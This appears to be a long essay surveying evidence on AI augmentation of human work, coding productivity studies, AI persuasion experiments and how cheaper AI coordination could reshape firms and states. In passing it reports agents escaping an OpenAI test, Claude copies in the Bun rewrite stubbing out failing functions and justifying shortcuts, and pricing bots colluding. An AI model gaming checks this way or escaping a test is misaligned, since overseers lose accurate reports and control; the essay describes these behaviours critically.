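Innovative Human Capital describes a large experiment with newer AI at Procter & Gamble, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals to work on real product-development problems, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, which shows that AI can do some of what a colleague does. But the experiment had no group in which AI worked by itself, so it does not show that people with AI do better than AI alone.

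More recently, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human experts in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They found that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed expert level on many well-specified tasks, including competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis. People kept a decisive advantage in working reliably over long periods, solving genuinely new problems, judging the limits of their own knowledge and learning from few examples. These complementary strengths favour teams of people and AI. But developers are trying to improve AI in all four areas, and the increasing length of the tasks it can complete suggests progress on at least long-term reliability.

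Open-ended research is a harder test. Narayanan describes a method in which AI agents get a few thousand dollars and a question that researchers have already studied. The researchers have not yet published their results, so the agents cannot copy them from the internet. The researchers then judge the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues tried this method on two cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected the results both times. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that people who understood the question would have had something to add in mid-2026, even where AI could do all the programming.

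Agents' unreliability may explain why people add so much. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same seven tasks out of ten, so its user can hand those over without checking the results. Or it might fail unpredictably at any of the ten, so the user has to check them all. Narayanan's group tested models released by three frontier developers over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have any two of the following properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, being fit for high-stakes work, and operating without supervision.

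### How often people hand over whole tasks

To track how people divide work with AI, Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. In November 2025, 52% of conversations on the Claude.ai website were augmentation and 45% were automation (Anthropic, 2026). Three months earlier, automation had been slightly ahead. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February, both on the website and in the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Automation is much more common in the API, where it made up 77% of use in August 2025.

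Experience with AI seems to make people collaborate with it more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports that experienced Claude users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply hand over an instruction. They may have learned that staying involved gives better results. Alternatively, people with harder problems, which need more discussion, may be more likely to keep using Claude.

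The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), adds a survey of users. Shinde reports in *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* that Claude augments people more than it replaces their effort in tasks from higher-paid jobs. Yet more than 35% of users expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their job security and pay. That may be because delegating works well for them, or because people who feel secure are happier to delegate.

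Counting conversations probably understates how much work people delegate, since a two-minute exchange about a recipe counts as much as an agent's afternoon of programming. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff built tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

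Anthropic sells these agents and is not a typical employer, but its experience matches what we would expect from the arithmetic. When AI does most of the work, people's attention is scarce and therefore valuable. Anthropic's experience also shows how the premise that people set the aims could fail even while people remain useful, since employees who read only summaries are in the same position as the founder with a thousand agents.

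### *AI as Normal Technology*

The most influential recent case for the augmentation view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity, which transformed society without becoming an actor in it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

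This argument relies on the claim that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Developers turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then restructure around them. This happened slowly with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. It took about 40 years for them to learn that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

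Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will leave people far behind at most tasks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) defends their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends more on learning and tools than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools.

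This is a fair answer to the point about evolution, but it doesn't resolve the harder problem, which is that AI systems can use most of the same tools and learn from the same records. Even if an AI beat unaided experts, experts using AI might still do better than the AI alone. The augmentation argument depends on whether they would, and in chess the answer changed over time.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more attention to recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argues that even if a company achieved it within a year, nobody would be put out of work overnight. New medicines would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and chaos would still prevent anyone from predicting the weather a year ahead. He now says the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's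 future effects unlike its past ones. He describes a race between AI-augmented people and AI systems acting alone, and hopes that people will win it and reach "co-superintelligence".

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, so METR's findings at Anthropic don't refute it. The thesis depends on barriers outside the laboratory. The 2025 guide argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when companies develop it, and that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard even if its aims are wrong. The Hugging Face attack counts against both claims, because agents running mostly on an unreleased model broke out of OpenAI's test. A defender could fairly reply that OpenAI failed to take known precautions, but then people stay in control only if companies take those precautions even when they are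 in a hurry.

### Whether augmentation is only a phase

The main objection to the augmentation argument is that people will be useful partners only until AI can do the work without them. Whenever a person is the slowest part of a process, a company has a reason to automate that part too. If AI research continues to accelerate, h could fall from 10% to zero in a few years, before people have turned their extra capability into lasting influence.

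Earlier forecasts of this kind were premature. The interim that Licklider thought might last 15 years has lasted more than 60. But for most of that time computers could not do open-ended work, so the interim's length so far is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

One reply is that people want other people to do certain things. Millions watch humans play chess, although any phone could beat the players. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues more broadly in *All Watched Over* that market forces need not drive people to hand control to AI, because an economy is ultimately about what humans value. Gold, for example, is worth a lot mainly because other people value it.

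Demand for human chess keeps some grandmasters employed, but it gives them no influence over anything else. Barak's broader argument holds only as long as people own enough for their preferences to matter. A firm run by AI could buy chips and electricity from another such firm without either needing a human customer for that trade. So human preferences can help people keep the influence they already have, but can't guarantee it on their own.

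Barak's essay is more a proposal for keeping people in charge than a prediction that they will be. He recalls the Californian hackers of the 1970s, who wanted to turn computers from tools of large institutions into tools of personal freedom, and who succeeded because computers became small and cheap. AI has been moving the other way, towards ever larger data centres, and he worries that power could by default end up with a few companies or with AI itself. He wants people to develop and deploy AI in ways that distribute its power, so that no company, government or AI system has a monopoly on intelligence.

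Law could also preserve a human role. If a statute says that a doctor must approve every prescription, h stays above zero even when AI prescribes better than any doctor. Narayanan thinks such limits will take hard political work. He considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI is well-behaved, and wants policy to prevent it. But the output lost to a legal requirement grows as AI improves. If a country's laws reserve 5% of the work in an industry for people, output per person there can rise at most twentyfold. Competition from exporters in a country without this limit would put pressure on the first country to change its law.

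Accountability gives companies a reason to keep people involved. A court can't imprison an AI agent or make it pay damages, so customers want a person or firm to answer for mistakes. Narayanan says AI isn't shrinking some parts of an engineer's job, including understanding software well enough to answer for it. However, a company could accept liability for its agents, buy insurance, and have nobody review what they do. Accountability preserves human judgement only where the law requires the person who signs off on a decision to understand it, for instance by making her explain it in court without the AI's help.

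## What individuals and small groups now achieve with AI

Software is the best field for testing whether AI gives people outsized capability. Programmers adopted it early, and the websites where they store their code record almost every step of their work, so researchers can trace a gain from the first line of code to the finished product. But the augmentation picture also requires that people gain influence, and someone who writes ten times as much code gains it only if other people use what she makes, pay for it or act on it.

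### Single tasks

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%, which is a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much it helps them.

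METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but the trial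 can't show by how much.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

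Some of this rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. By April 2026, the estimated gain from AI was about 46%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the company didn't choose at random who used AI, and different methods put the average effect of adopting it between 14% and 42%.

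The median pull request nearly doubled in size, which suggests that people weren't inflating the count to meet the public target, for example by splitting one change into several. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total output of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end. The company therefore increased its output partly by having people check less of it. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes than before, but this measure misses faults that take a long time to appear.

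This company also had unusually good conditions, including unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The gain was 44% in newer projects but only about 12%, and not statistically significant, in projects started before 2022.

### From code to products that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the later stages too. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. It estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

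| Stage of the work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than AI agents did.

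The gains shrink because each stage also needs human effort, such as reviewing changes, testing that they work together and deciding what to release. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a standard economic formula. If we set both inputs to 1 before AI, the values that best fit their data give

Y = (0.75 X^−3 + 0.25 H^−3)^(−1/3)

where Y is the output of one stage, X is what arrives from the stage before and H is the human effort at that stage. If people put in no more effort than before, H stays at 1, and Y can never exceed 1.59 however large X becomes. Five such stages separate lines of code from releases. Tripling the amount of code raises releases by about 9%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise them by less than 10%.

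Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it applies to AI that only writes code. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows, presumably because they also help with later stages. The bottleneck therefore moves as AI improves, and a forecast that assumed humans would always do the review and testing would probably underestimate future gains.

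Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after release didn't increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which doesn't need to attract users.

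The effect on output also looks much smaller across all programmers. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions that American programmers publish in Python, but that this has raised output by only 3.6%. Their estimate is lower than that of Demirer and colleagues partly because it averages over everybody, including people who hardly use AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues study people who adopted it.

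### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Averages can hide what a skilled person achieves under the best conditions. Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, before language models could help, in a language called Zig. Programmers manage the computer's memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in this kept making Bun crash or waste memory. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

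By 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner thought that translating it into Rust by hand would take three engineers a year, and that they couldn't improve anything else in that time. He translated it with Claude in 11 days in May (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write the results down as a guide. He tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, so that the writer's reasons for it couldn't sway them. At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, and at one point they had about 16,000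 errors to fix before the program would run.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. When he saw a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had led to it instead of correcting the code himself. About two minutes after he started the full translation, the agents began to disrupt one another's work with commands that affected shared files, so he banned those commands. When he later asked them to remove the errors, they replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their shortcuts. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any shortcut that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

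Sumner also made the main decisions. He chose to translate everything at once because that had worked better when he translated another program for Bun's first version. He also chose to keep the Rust code close to the original so that his colleagues could still understand it. Willison (2026) calls the project an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents. Few people could have directed it, and Sumner knew this program better than anyone.

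Bun's developers had done much of the human work before the 11 days began. Over the years, they had written tests that make more than a million checks. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged, and the agents could always find out whether they had succeeded. The goal was also unusually clear. The new program had to do what the old one did, so nobody had to work out what users wanted.

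If Sumner's estimate is right, 11 days of his time replaced roughly 700 days of work, a gain of more than sixtyfold. But the estimate is his own, and he works for Anthropic. The 11 days also cover only the translation. Afterwards the team did 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults introduced by the translation. When Sumner published his account in July, eight weeks after accepting the new code, the Rust version was still available to the public only as a preview.

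The result was still a working product. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs in the old version and runs 2% to 5% faster. Anthropic had been using it since June in its programming agent, Claude Code, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy.

Sumner had access that most programmers lacked. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the prices customers pay. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that American export controls had made the model unavailable when he met Sumner. Sumner also didn't have to look for users, because Bun already had millions. He therefore avoided nearly every bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe, and his case is better evidence of what AI makes possible than of what an ordinary programmer can expect.

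### Small companies and solo founders

The US Census Bureau counted nearly 30 million businesses without employees in 2022, and their sales averaged less than $60,000 a year. Still, investors and AI executives often predict that tiny companies will soon rival large ones. In 2024 Sam Altman said that he and other technology executives had a bet on when a one-person company would first be worth a billion dollars.

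Carta, which keeps shareholder records for startups, reported in 2025 that about 36% of new companies on its platform in the first half of that year had a single founder, up from about 24% in 2019. AI may have contributed, but the rise began well before coding agents became common in 2025. The figure also counts only founders, and a company with one founder may go on to hire hundreds of people.

Revenue per employee, which investors like to quote, is a poor measure of what AI adds. Suppose a company with ten employees and $2 million in sales dismisses half its staff and spends their salaries on AI. Its revenue per employee doubles, although it sells no more and its costs are the same. Some very small companies were also already valuable before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to buy it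 for $19 billion in 2014. Smartphones and app stores had given both companies a cheap way to reach a huge audience.

Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing it, is a clearer example from the AI period. Maor Shlomo founded it alone and sold it to the website company Wix for about $80 million in June 2025, when it was about six months old and had eight employees. The sale shows how quickly a few people can now build something valuable, though not how often others try and fail. Wix was also a much larger company and already had a customer base.

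### Persuasion and political reach

Political campaigners have to change people's minds as well as reach them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

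AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control chat did. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After training against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

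AI seems to persuade people better than trained debaters mainly because it can say more. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. These limits cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

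In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

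This could still give a small group a political reach it never had. The canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and one activist with enough computing power could have AI hold that many in an afternoon. But as with new apps, she would still have to find an audience, in this case 10,000 people willing to spend about 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine. The researchers paid their participants to do so. Finding them would be easier for a party with millions of supporters' phone numbers, or for a company whose chatbot people already talk to every day.

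Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. It could also strengthen those who can afford the best models, or the companies that build the models and decide which positions they can be used to argue for.

### Who gains most

AI can narrow the relative gap in output between programmers while widening the absolute gap. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside a programmer raised commits by 217% among the quarter of developers who had been least active before adopting AI, and by 62% among the most active. The least active had made about 0.4 commits a week, so they gained less than one, while the most active had made about 21 and gained nearly 13.

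Commits measure activity rather than skill, and the evidence on whether AI helps experienced or inexperienced people more is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains didn't differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. Managers gained most, at about 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. He and colleagues also cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained most. In programming, they report, Daniotti and colleagues' results show that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. The difference is probably because beginners can follow good advice on a routine question but have trouble noticing a subtle mistake in a large program.

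People's gains from AI may grow over time because they get more practice or because the models improve. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose as developers gained experience with AI, but couldn't separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These users' gains levelled off for some months, then rose sharply when a much better model came out, which suggests that the model mattered more than practice. If so, latecomers can quickly catch up with early users, provided that everyone can get the same model.

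Not everyone can afford heavy use of AI. By April 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, twenty times as much as nine months earlier. That is little compared with an American engineer's salary, but a lot for a student or a freelancer in a poor country. How much AI people can afford may come to matter more than the skills they start with.

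People who already have an audience seem best placed to turn these gains into influence. When anyone can produce a competent app or a persuasive message, competence alone attracts less attention, and users have more reason to rely on names they know. Sumner's work reached millions of people because they already used Bun, while many developers who published a new app found hardly any users. AI helps people without an audience more when their project doesn't need one. A shopkeeper who builds her own stock-keeping system benefits even if nobody else uses it, though her gain wouldn't show up in app store data.

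## Why cheaper coordination could weaken institutions and favour new groups

AI can make one person very productive, but she still has to deal with landlords, employers and tax offices that act for thousands of people at once. Much of these organisations' power comes from how hard it is for people to act together. Tenants who share a landlord rarely bargain as a group, because somebody would have to find them all, get them to agree and stop them from backing out. If AI makes this easy, large institutions could lose some of their advantage even if nobody sets out to attack them.

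### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all. A manufacturer could in principle buy every part and every hour of work from whoever offered the best price that day. Coase answered that using a market has costs of its own, now called transaction costs. An employer avoids many of these costs by hiring people once and then telling them what to do. But managing people is expensive too, so a firm does a task itself only when

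c + m < p + t

where c is the cost of doing the work in-house, m the cost of managing it, p the price an outsider charges and t the transaction cost of dealing with the outsider.

Suppose a publisher can translate a book in-house for £1,000 plus £200 of management. An outside translator charges £900, but finding her, agreeing terms and checking her work costs another £400. The publisher keeps the job in-house because that costs £1,200 in total, while hiring her would cost £1,300. If AI agents halve the £400 transaction cost, hiring her becomes cheaper, at £1,100. But if they also cut the cost of management to £50, the in-house translation costs £1,050 and the publisher still keeps the job.

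Under Coase's theory, cheaper coordination can therefore make organisations smaller or larger. They shrink if AI lowers the cost of dealing with outsiders more than the cost of managing insiders, and grow if it does the opposite.

### From the firm to the state

In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation applies Coase's reasoning to governments. People who live near a factory could in principle own the right to clean air and sell some of it to the factory. But thousands of them would have to negotiate, so it is easier for a government to estimate the damage and tax the smoke. Governments also save people the trouble of agreeing on time zones and units of measurement. Hammond thinks liberal states grew as industrial society became more complex.

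Institutions can adapt to transaction costs even if their leaders have never read Coase, because firms that do the wrong things in-house lose money, and governments that expand too far can face a revolt or break up, as the Soviet Union did. Hammond therefore expects a technology that changes transaction costs to change institutions too. He admits that competition puts less pressure on governments than on firms, so an outdated agency may survive for a long time. Governments also do more than save transaction costs. For example, they tax some people to support others, and the taxpayers might not agree to this even if bargaining were easy.

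### Easier dissent

Unpopular governments benefit when discontented people don't know how many others agree with them. Hammond argues that the internet removed this protection in the Arab Spring, and that China's leaders responded by investing more in online surveillance. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules requiring AI services like ChatGPT to verify their users and pass security reviews. An AI agent could do more for a protest movement than a social network can, because it could draft demands, assign jobs and track who had done theirs.

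So far, easier organising hasn't made protest more successful. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65% in the 1990s. One possible reason is that a crowd brought together online within days has no organisation that can negotiate or survive arrests. AI could supply some of that organisation, but movements would still need people willing to go to prison.

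Governments can also give dissenters some of what they want. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) notes that democracies answered the mass movements of the early 20th century with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. Those movements changed the state a great deal without replacing it.

### Overloaded regulators

Filing a complaint or a lawsuit takes effort, which limits how many reach a public office. Suppose a tribunal receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide 1,000. If AI makes filing so easy that 1,500 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 500 a month, and after two years new claimants must wait a year. The tribunal is then much less useful, although it decides as many cases as before.

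Hammond expects this to happen to many agencies. In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, he describes a future in which new medicines pile up at the drug regulator and accountants use AI to make their clients' affairs too complicated to audit. He also expects lawsuits to overwhelm the courts, which would push commercial disputes into private arbitration.

The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how well a state can see and measure its society. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to start an arms race over legibility, in which citizens and companies use AI to hide their activities and officials use it to uncover them. The American tax agency's software now automatically starts audits of low-paid workers who claim a certain tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough to check with rigid rules. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns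 of the rich.

An agency is therefore likely to be overloaded only if the people it deals with adopt AI faster than it does. Hammond thinks this is the default in the United States, where procurement rules, judicial review and public-sector unions slow reform.

### Leaving for private services

People accept searches at an airport that they wouldn't accept in the street. Hammond expects AI to make more places work like airports, because cheap surveillance and new weapons will make people want protection from one another. Private organisations can provide that protection more easily than governments, since they can exclude people and don't have to respect the same rights. He imagines neighbourhoods with their own drones, schools with AI tutors, and arbitrators that settle a dispute in an afternoon.

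Hammond's main precedent is ride-hailing. A passenger who waves down a taxi can't compare prices or judge the driver beforehand, which gave cities a reason to license taxis and set fares. Apps such as Uber show passengers the price and the driver's ratings in advance. Hammond says that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing companies.

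He doesn't say which five years he means. Taxis probably still made about a quarter of the combined trips in 2019, so the 10% figure seems to fit the pandemic better than the years before it. The fall was still remarkably fast. New York lost control of the market for a few years, then regained much of that control by regulating the companies. In 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers.

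People who leave a public service can also harm it out of proportion to their number. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the service loses its most effective critics. If the parents who care most about quality buy private AI tutoring, the public school loses the people most likely to complain when it gets worse.

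### Small organisations against large ones

Large companies can afford specialists and managers to coordinate them. Hammond expects AI to give small companies the same abilities, and predicts that in the early 2030s groups of three people directing teams of AIs will create companies worth billions. He argues that AI workers don't shirk, so supervising them costs little. He also expects software to negotiate and carry out agreements between firms, until it becomes hard to tell where one firm ends and the next begins.

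Hammond's reasoning is incomplete because large companies can use the same agents. A firm with 100,000 employees could save far more on management than three founders could. It may also own factories, data or a famous brand, which a rival can't get through cheaper coordination. Hammond's scenario includes a handful of companies worth trillions alongside the tiny ones. Medium-sized organisations that exist mainly to coordinate specialists seem more at risk than either the giants or the tiny firms.

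### The narrow corridor

Weaker government doesn't necessarily mean more freedom. Hammond follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only while state and society are about equally strong. A state that is much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses it, while one that is much weaker becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralised but orderly, with Afghanistan, where the state was so weak that the Taliban could offer to provide order.

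Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could have AI watch every camera continuously and punish every minor offence. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and the police usually ignore it. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely, so perfect enforcement could be oppressive even if the laws stayed the same.

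On the other hand, companies, activists and criminals might adopt AI so much faster than the state that the state could no longer govern them. Hammond adds that the weakened institutions might then no longer be there when more dangerous AI arrived.

The corridor is a useful image but hard to test. Nobody has measured its width, so almost any outcome can be made to fit afterwards. It also treats strength as a single quantity, although a state can be good at surveillance but bad at providing services. For example, a government could use AI to track every protester while its housing office still took almost a year to hear a complaint.

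### How agents could form a group

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is the most detailed proposal for replacing some of what governments do. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Under his proposal, everyone would have a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains with other people's agents. Today, a factory that wants to increase its emissions can often count on residents not organising. With the proposed system, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name the price at which all the residents would accept the pollution.

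Coordinating through AI agents saves a lot of work because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the group. Four thousand tenants form about eight million pairs. If each tenant's agent instead sends that tenant's terms to a shared system, four thousand messages are enough to find out what most tenants would accept.

The tenants then face the problem of who goes first, since anyone who withholds rent alone may be evicted. An agent can solve this by committing its tenant to join only if at least 3,000 others do. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make such commitments common, in contracts that software carries out automatically.

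*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a way of making promises that people don't have. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that computer programs can cooperate in this situation if they can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that cooperates only with an identical program. A player who wants to betray must submit a different program, and the other player's program will detect the difference and betray in return. This works well for short programs, but reading the billions of numbers in a modern AI model doesn't reveal what it will do.

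Easier coordination also helps harmful groups. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Similar evidence comes from German petrol stations after they adopted pricing software in 2017. Landlords could use such software against their tenants. But large, scattered groups probably have more to gain, because a few landlords could already coordinate without software, while four thousand tenants could not.

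### A noise dispute between neighbours

Suppose playing the drums in the evening is worth £30 a month to a musician, and the noise costs her three neighbours £8, £12 and £15, or £35 in all. The agents find that if she practised in the late afternoon instead, playing would be worth £24 to her and the noise would cost the neighbours £2, £6 and £2, or £10 in all.

If she has a right to make noise, the neighbours have to pay her to move her practice, and £10 a month would leave everyone better off. If they have a right to quiet, she has to pay them, and £15 would be enough.

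| | Musician, per month | Neighbours together, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Right to noise, no deal | £30 | −£35 |
| Right to noise, neighbours pay £10 | £34 | −£20 |
| Right to quiet, no deal | £0 | £0 |
| Right to quiet, musician pays £15 | £9 | £5 |

Both deals lead to afternoon practice and a total benefit of £14. This illustrates Coase's other famous argument, that when bargaining is easy, people will find the most valuable arrangement no matter who starts with the right.

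Without agents, the four might each need two hours to work this out. If their time is worth £15 an hour, the negotiation costs £120. If there is a right to make noise, the deal improves the total by £19 a month, so recovering the £120 would take more than six months. Most people would put up with the noise or ask the council to ban it, and a ban would lose the £14. An agent that negotiated for a few pence would make the deal worthwhile at once.

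### Whom the agents serve

Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, claims that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs, and he hopes agents will represent people faithfully. Whether they do may depend on who supplies them. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent that a platform lends them. The platform's agent may work better on its own site but steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent also serves their interests. If the musician's landlord supplied all four agents, the neighbours might end up with the arrangement that suited the landlord.

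Even a loyal agent can misunderstand its user. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for the best match. When people differ in enough ways, small errors in the clones add up, and a person does better by meeting just two candidates herself. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, AI models do well on average partly by doing worse in rare situations. An agent might therefore represent a typical office worker well but misjudge what a night-shift nurse needs.

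Agents can also leave everybody worse off even when each does its job. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI can write a tailored letter for every vacancy. Employers then receive far too many, and a good letter no longer shows that the applicant is keen. They suggest that platforms may have to charge for messages, which would bring back some of the transaction costs that agents removed. In bargaining, a stubborn agent gets a better price from a flexible one, so each side has a reason to choose a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents may reach no deal.

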